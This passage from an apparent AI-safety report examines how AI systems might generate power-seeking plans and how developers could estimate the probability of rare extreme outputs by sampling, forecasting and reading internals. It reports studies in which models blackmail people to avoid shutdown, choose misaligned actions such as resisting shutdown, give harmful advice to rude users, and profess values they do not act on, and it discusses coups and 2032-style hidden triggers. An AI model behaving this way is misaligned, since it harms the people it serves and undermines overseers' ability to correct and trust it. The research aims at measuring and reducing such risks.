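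Plans in ordinary language should be easier to monitor, as long as the agent follows the written plan. But a familiar plan can still be dangerous. Coups are among the most familiar ways to seize power, and about half of recorded attempts succeed. The argument is a better reason to expect that people would recognise an extreme plan than that the plan would fail.

### Research ideas before and after execution

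A good test of a scorer is whether the plans it rates highly turn out well. No one can run that test on power grabs, but researchers have run it on research ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found a common pattern in earlier studies, in which reviewers judged models' ideas highly novel but often less feasible or less well grounded than people's.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, went further and had people carry the ideas out. They randomly assigned each of 43 experts one idea about language technology, written either by another expert or by a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The participants spent an average of 103 hours on the work and could change details of the experiments but not the main method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The table compares average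 scores out of 10 with those that reviewers had given the same ideas beforehand:

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas also ended with lower scores, but when each idea is counted once, by its average score, that difference could be due to chance. This is strong evidence that reviewers had overrated the model's ideas, but only weak evidence that those ideas were worse than people's.

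The finding probably transfers in part to plans for seizing power. Research ideas are relatively easy to judge, because experts see the results of many projects and can learn from them. Few people have seen even one power grab from the inside, so experts would probably find it harder to judge a plan for one from its description. The model's ideas lost nearly two points on effectiveness, the most relevant measure.

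Other differences limit the comparison. Researchers value novelty, but someone seizing power could use a method that has worked before. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may write better plans and judge them better. And the experiment compared averages, whereas a system that samples a million plans needs only one that works.

Finding that one plan would still require a good scorer. Si and colleagues found that scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases. If the correlation were 0.2 and scores followed a bell curve, the top-rated plan of 1,000 would on average be about 0.65 standard deviations better than a random plan, compared with 3.2 for a perfect scorer.

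One could test a scorer on real coups by asking it to predict the outcomes of attempts made after its training data ended, since the model might have seen the outcomes of earlier ones in training. The scorer would have to beat the 73% accuracy achieved by knowing only whether elite officers led the attempt. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing 80% accuracy from 73% would take about 300 attempts, or 60 years of data at five attempts a year.

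### Writing about takeover as a source of motives

Human writing can also affect how often a model proposes to seize power. Much of what people have written about seizing power is disapproving, so a model that imitates this writing may learn the objections along with the methods. But in many stories an AI takes over, and a model told that it is an AI may treat those stories as a guide to how it should behave.

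Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different collections of text. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action. The added documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second:

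| Training text | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. Many of the added documents described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it, much as disapproving human writing describes a power grab and explains what is wrong with it. The experiment supports the idea that such writing can make a model less inclined to seize power, even though it also teaches the model that seizing power is an option.

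The effect partly survived post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after post-training, so the harm from bad examples may be easier to remove than it appears from the base models.

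These models chose between two prewritten actions instead of proposing a plan, and they were too small to carry out a complicated one. A fall from 45% to 9% reduces the odds of the misaligned action by a factor of about eight. If the odds of a one-in-a-billion plan fell by the same factor, drawing eight times as many samples could offset the improvement. The experiment doesn't show whether the odds of the rarest plans would change by more or less than that.

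Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a similar influence in much larger models. Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios where they faced shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that safety training hadn't covered such situations well, so the models fell back on expectations about AI from their original training text, probably from science fiction. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude.

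They then trained a model on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In another experiment, training on examples of an AI declining to misbehave reduced misaligned actions from 22% to 15%, while examples that also included ethical reasoning reduced them to about 3%. Text that explains why a seizure of power is wrong may therefore reduce misaligned behavior more than text that only shows someone refraining from it.

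Stories that aren't about AI can also affect how an assistant behaves. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people. In 100 of them, a helpful character began to give subtly harmful advice after an insult. The resulting assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. Assistants also picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled them, such as helpful rather than dismissive ones.

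This makes the tone of writing about power more important. A story about a cruel tyrant may have little influence on an assistant trained to be helpful, but a sympathetic account of a capable person who seizes power for the public good could have more. The experiments tested advice and minor habits, though, and no one has shown that the effect extends to plans for taking control.

### How long the influence lasts

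Later training can easily override what a model has learned from documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens of text about a fictional shipping business whose dispatchers followed a charter of ethical rules even when breaking it would be more profitable. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

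Changing just 164 of the fine-tuning examples to favour profit over the charter reduced that figure to 13%, but the model endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, a model often reasoned about the charter, and sometimes quoted it, before choosing the more profitable option.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports another limit. The experiment used documents to teach a model that exploiting flaws in a test is compatible with good behaviour, to try to stop it from misbehaving in other ways once it learned to exploit tests. The model defended the belief even in debate, but the belief didn't prevent the wider misbehaviour. Putting a similar message in the prompt during training did prevent it.

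In both cases, a model's statements about its values were a poor predictor of what it had learned to do. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but the training they used rewarded harmless behaviour. They don't claim that documents would prevent a model from learning to cheat if training rewarded cheating. Human disapproval of power grabs may therefore keep extreme plans rare in a base model but give little protection after training that rewards success by any means.

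Removing stories about AI takeover from the training data might lead a model to propose fewer takeovers modelled on fiction, many of which would probably fail. The model would still know about coups, because they are part of the ordinary history of at least 94 countries.

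## Estimating the probability of plans too rare to observe

A million sampled plans with no extreme plan among them are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If extreme plans have a probability of p, then N independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − p)^N. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, so a clean test rules out higher rates with 95% confidence:

upper limit on p ≈ 3/N

If a million sampled plans include no extreme ones, the true rate of extreme plans could still be three in a million. At that rate, best-of-10,000 selection would choose an extreme plan about 3% of the time if the scorer ranked such plans first.

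Selecting among more plans requires a larger test. Best-of-n multiplies a plan's probability by at most n, so showing that it chooses an extreme plan with probability at most ε takes about 3n/ε sampled plans, none of them extreme. For best-of-1,000 and a risk of one in a million per request, that is three billion plans. A developer could instead run the complete system three million times and check only the chosen plans. This requires as many samples but far less checking, and the result holds only for the scorer used in the test.

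The prompts also have to be a fair sample. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 plans for each of 1,000 prompts, and none of the million plans is extreme. Up to 0.3% of prompts could still produce extreme plans regularly, because the test covered only 1,000 prompts.

Testing one answer per prompt can miss rare harmful answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training and had another model judge the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Judging mistakes could explain part of the increase, because a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would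 flag at least one answer for 63% of requests. But Olmo's 17.9% suggests that this judge made fewer mistakes than that.

### Making the rare event common

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the general problem, which they call low probability estimation. They did the work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that studies the theory of AI alignment. Given a distribution of inputs D, a model M and a test C that returns 1 for the outputs of concern, the task is to estimate

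P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D

when this probability is too small for ordinary sampling. A million ordinary samples will almost certainly give an estimate of zero whether the true value is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

Importance sampling draws from an altered distribution in which extreme plans are common, then corrects for the change. Each extreme plan drawn gets a weight equal to its original probability divided by its altered probability. Suppose extreme plans have a probability of one in a million, and an altered model makes them all 100,000 times as likely. In 1,000 draws, about 100 plans will be extreme, each with a weight of 1/100,000. The weights add up to 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 draws gives the correct probability of one in a million. But if the altered model hardly ever produces the most common kind of extreme plan, the estimate will usually be much too low.

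Wu and Hilton also tested activation extrapolation, which doesn't need to find an example of the rare event. It fits a distribution to a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) on ordinary inputs, then calculates how often activations drawn from that distribution would produce the rare output. The best version splits each set of activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. About 65,000 runs provide four billion artificial combinations, but the method assumes the two parts are independent.

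The tests used tiny language models with one, two or four layers. The inputs were random strings of tokens, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words, and the rare event was a particular token being the model's top prediction. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured them by running each model about four billion times on each type of input, then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling did best, followed by the method that combines parts of activations. Fitting a simple bell curve barely beat guessing a constant.

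This ranking depended on a correction that Wu and Hilton fitted using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know in practice, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. When they repeated the tests without the correction, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while combining parts of activations tended to overestimate. Their own method moves a set of activations toward the rare output in stages. It beat or matched the others when errors in both directions counted about equally, but combining parts did better when underestimates counted for much more. The second case is more relevant to extreme plans, because overestimating their probability is usually safer than underestimating it.

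### Estimating risk from a model's internals

Some rare events may be impossible to find by searching. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a kind of scrambled code. Nobody could in practice find an input that produces a chosen code, but we can easily estimate that code's probability by treating the output as random.

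The talk *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) described a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers might fail to write newspaper articles from 2032 convincing enough to trigger the bad behaviour. But they could randomise details such as the president's name, so that a few versions might be convincing, and then look inside the model for a combination of signals that would trigger it.

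The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* illustrates the calculation. If a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active 1% of the time, the estimated probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. The estimate's main weakness is that it assumes the features are independent. If all 20 were always active together, the probability would be 1%. Features related to money, access and secrecy might well be active together in a plan to seize power.

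Hilton acknowledged that importance sampling still outperformed methods that use a model's internals. ARC had therefore turned to simpler networks with random weights. Its guiding conjecture is that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method based on the network's structure can estimate it at least as well, though it may need a hint about where to look. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) supports the conjecture for wide, untrained networks. Trained networks are harder because the method has to find the structure that training created.

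When an audience member objected that real threats would be more complex and interactive, Hilton agreed that a practical method would have to cover long outputs and the use of software tools. Hilton called this "scarily ambitious".

### From single tokens to whole answers

Three papers from 2026 extend rare-event sampling to complete texts. Angell and colleagues sample from a model altered by adding a vector to its activations that makes harmful answers more likely. They matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Even with 20 times fewer samples, a test that would need a trillion ordinary samples would still need 50 billion.

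Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare events without altering the model. Their system writes many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to copy the ones that seem to be heading toward the rare event and drop some of the others. Suppose there are 1,000 partial answers, each with a weight of 0.001, and 10 look promising. The system might replace those 10 with 500 copies that split their total weight, giving each copy a weight of 0.00002. If 100 of the copies end in the rare event and no other answer does, the estimate is 0.002. The procedure resembles stepwise selection, except that it uses weights to track how much the copying and dropping have changed the odds. Liu and colleagues proved that the estimate is correct on average however the system groups the partial answers, though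 poor grouping makes it less precise.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) instead takes a random walk through complete texts. It rewrites them as in power sampling, but also uses their scores for the rare behaviour to choose which versions to keep.

Importance sampling is especially difficult for long plans because the corrections for each token multiply. If an altered model makes each of a plan's 1,000 tokens 10% more likely, the plan's weight is about 10⁻⁴¹. Small differences between plans then produce large differences in weight, and a few plans can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by using the altered model only for the opening of an answer and the original model for the rest. That may work well when the opening decides whether the model refuses, but a plan could become extreme at a late step.

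None of these three papers estimates the risk from an agent that acts, sees the results and changes its plan. Parulekar and Liu leave multi-step failures to future work. An estimator for agents would have to simulate the agent's surroundings as well as its text, and errors in the simulation could matter more than errors in the sampling.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A developer can also measure many prompts and extrapolate from the riskiest. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the behaviour of interest. They take the ten highest values in a small test and fit the law

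log(1/Q) = A × m^(−c)

where m is the number of prompts, Q is the typical elicitation probability of the riskiest of them, and A and c are constants. Each tenfold increase in m therefore shrinks log(1/Q) by the same proportion. For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of one in a billion, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in a million:

| Prompts | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
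|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |

A small test in which no answer shows the behaviour can therefore still warn of a serious risk in wider use.

Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk from the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. For requests about dangerous substances, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the remaining errors must have been very large. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

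They also tested forecasts of power-seeking and of attempts by a model to avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under up to 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a health or sales assistant. When no instructions in the small test made the misaligned answer more likely than not, forecasts of the worst case were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. These are the most relevant results for extreme plans, but choosing between two written answers is much easier than devising a plan, and a model that does one may not do the other.

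The method needs elicitation probabilities above zero. In most of the experiments on dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which a model can calculate directly. An extreme plan can be worded in countless ways, so a developer would have to estimate its probability by sampling. With 500 samples per prompt, a probability of one in a million will almost always look like zero, which leaves nothing to extrapolate. Importance sampling could help, and Angell and colleagues used it to forecast average and worst-case harm on new prompts.

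The trend may also change outside the tested range. A model that changes its behaviour only when a prompt suggests the year is 2032 could show no trend before such a prompt appears. The fitted law can also overestimate the probability, because it has no ceiling below 100% and so predicts that some prompt will eventually elicit the behaviour almost every time. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from a thousand prompts to a billion takes six.

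### How coverage grows with repeated sampling

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. A test with one attempt at each of 100 such problems would have shown no successes about 98% of the time, although the model could solve some of them with more attempts.

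Coverage also grew on longer tasks. In SWE-bench Lite, a test of repairing real software, each attempt was a complete session of reading and editing code with tools. One model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. Repeated sampling can therefore find rare successes among long sequences of actions, though these successes were ordinary repairs that a program could check.

In many of these tests, average coverage after k attempts roughly followed

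coverage ≈ e^(−a × k^(−b))

where a and b are positive constants. This is surprising, because the chance of failing at any one problem is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the slower growth by differences between problems. After k attempts, most of the remaining failures come from problems with a success rate below about 1/k. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 1/k of the problems are that hard, and the average failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1). After 100 attempts it is about 1%, whereas a single problem with a 50% success rate would have a failure rate of about 10⁻³⁰.

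More generally, they proved that the power law holds for large k when the share of problems with a success rate below x is proportional to x^b for small x. Under mild conditions, the reverse is also true. Llama 3 8B departed from the law when researchers tried to make it answer harmful requests. It eventually answered every request, so no group of very resistant requests slowed the growth.

The power law describes the stage at which most problems have been solved and the hardest remain. When an extreme behaviour is still very rare, coverage after k samples is instead close to k times the behaviour's average probability, and the riskiest prompts contribute most of that average. A curve that fits mathematics problems well therefore can't be used to predict how soon the first extreme plan will appear.

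Schaeffer and colleagues can predict coverage with far fewer samples by fitting a distribution to the success rates. But if a problem has no successes in N attempts, they know only that its success rate is probably below about 1/N, and their estimate of how far below depends on the shape they choose for the distribution. If every prompt in a test of extreme plans has no successes, the estimate depends almost entirely on that choice.

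### Recognising extreme plans and covering the right prompts

All these methods need a reliable way to tell whether a sampled plan is extreme. ARC assumes a "catastrophe detector" in its theory but says it doesn't yet know how to build one. If a judge misses half of all extreme plans, the limit from a clean test doubles from 3/N to 6/N. False alarms matter more when the event is very rare. If one plan in a billion is extreme and the judge wrongly flags one in a million, it raises about 1,000 false alarms for every extreme plan.

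People could check the flagged plans, but some would still be hard to classify. In Veedrac's story about paperclips, for instance, the dangerous plan was a short program that didn't mention power. Methods that steer sampling toward whatever the judge flags could also concentrate on plans it flags wrongly. Liu and colleagues define their rare events by a learned evaluator's score, so their estimate is correct for the probability of a high score but not necessarily for the probability of real harm.

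The test prompts also have to represent those the system will receive in use. Jones and colleagues assume that both come from the same distribution, but note that people who misuse a model may adapt their prompts to it. Angell and colleagues found that even ordinary rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In a refinement loop, the system writes the later prompts itself, so a test of only users' first requests would omit most of the prompts.

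A developer could test a distribution wide enough to include every prompt that might occur, but the guarantee would be weaker for improbable prompts, as a quantilizer's is. To limit the risk to one in 100 million for a prompt with a probability of 10⁻¹² in that distribution, the developer would have to show that the overall probability of an extreme plan is at most 10⁻²⁰. Showing this by ordinary sampling would take about 3 × 10²⁰ draws with no extreme plans, which is why ARC wants methods that can estimate such small probabilities without finding an example.

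Jones and colleagues suggest also measuring elicitation probabilities during use, and updating the forecast as the highest values rise. The forecast would then draw on real prompts, but the model's behaviour could still change suddenly and without warning.
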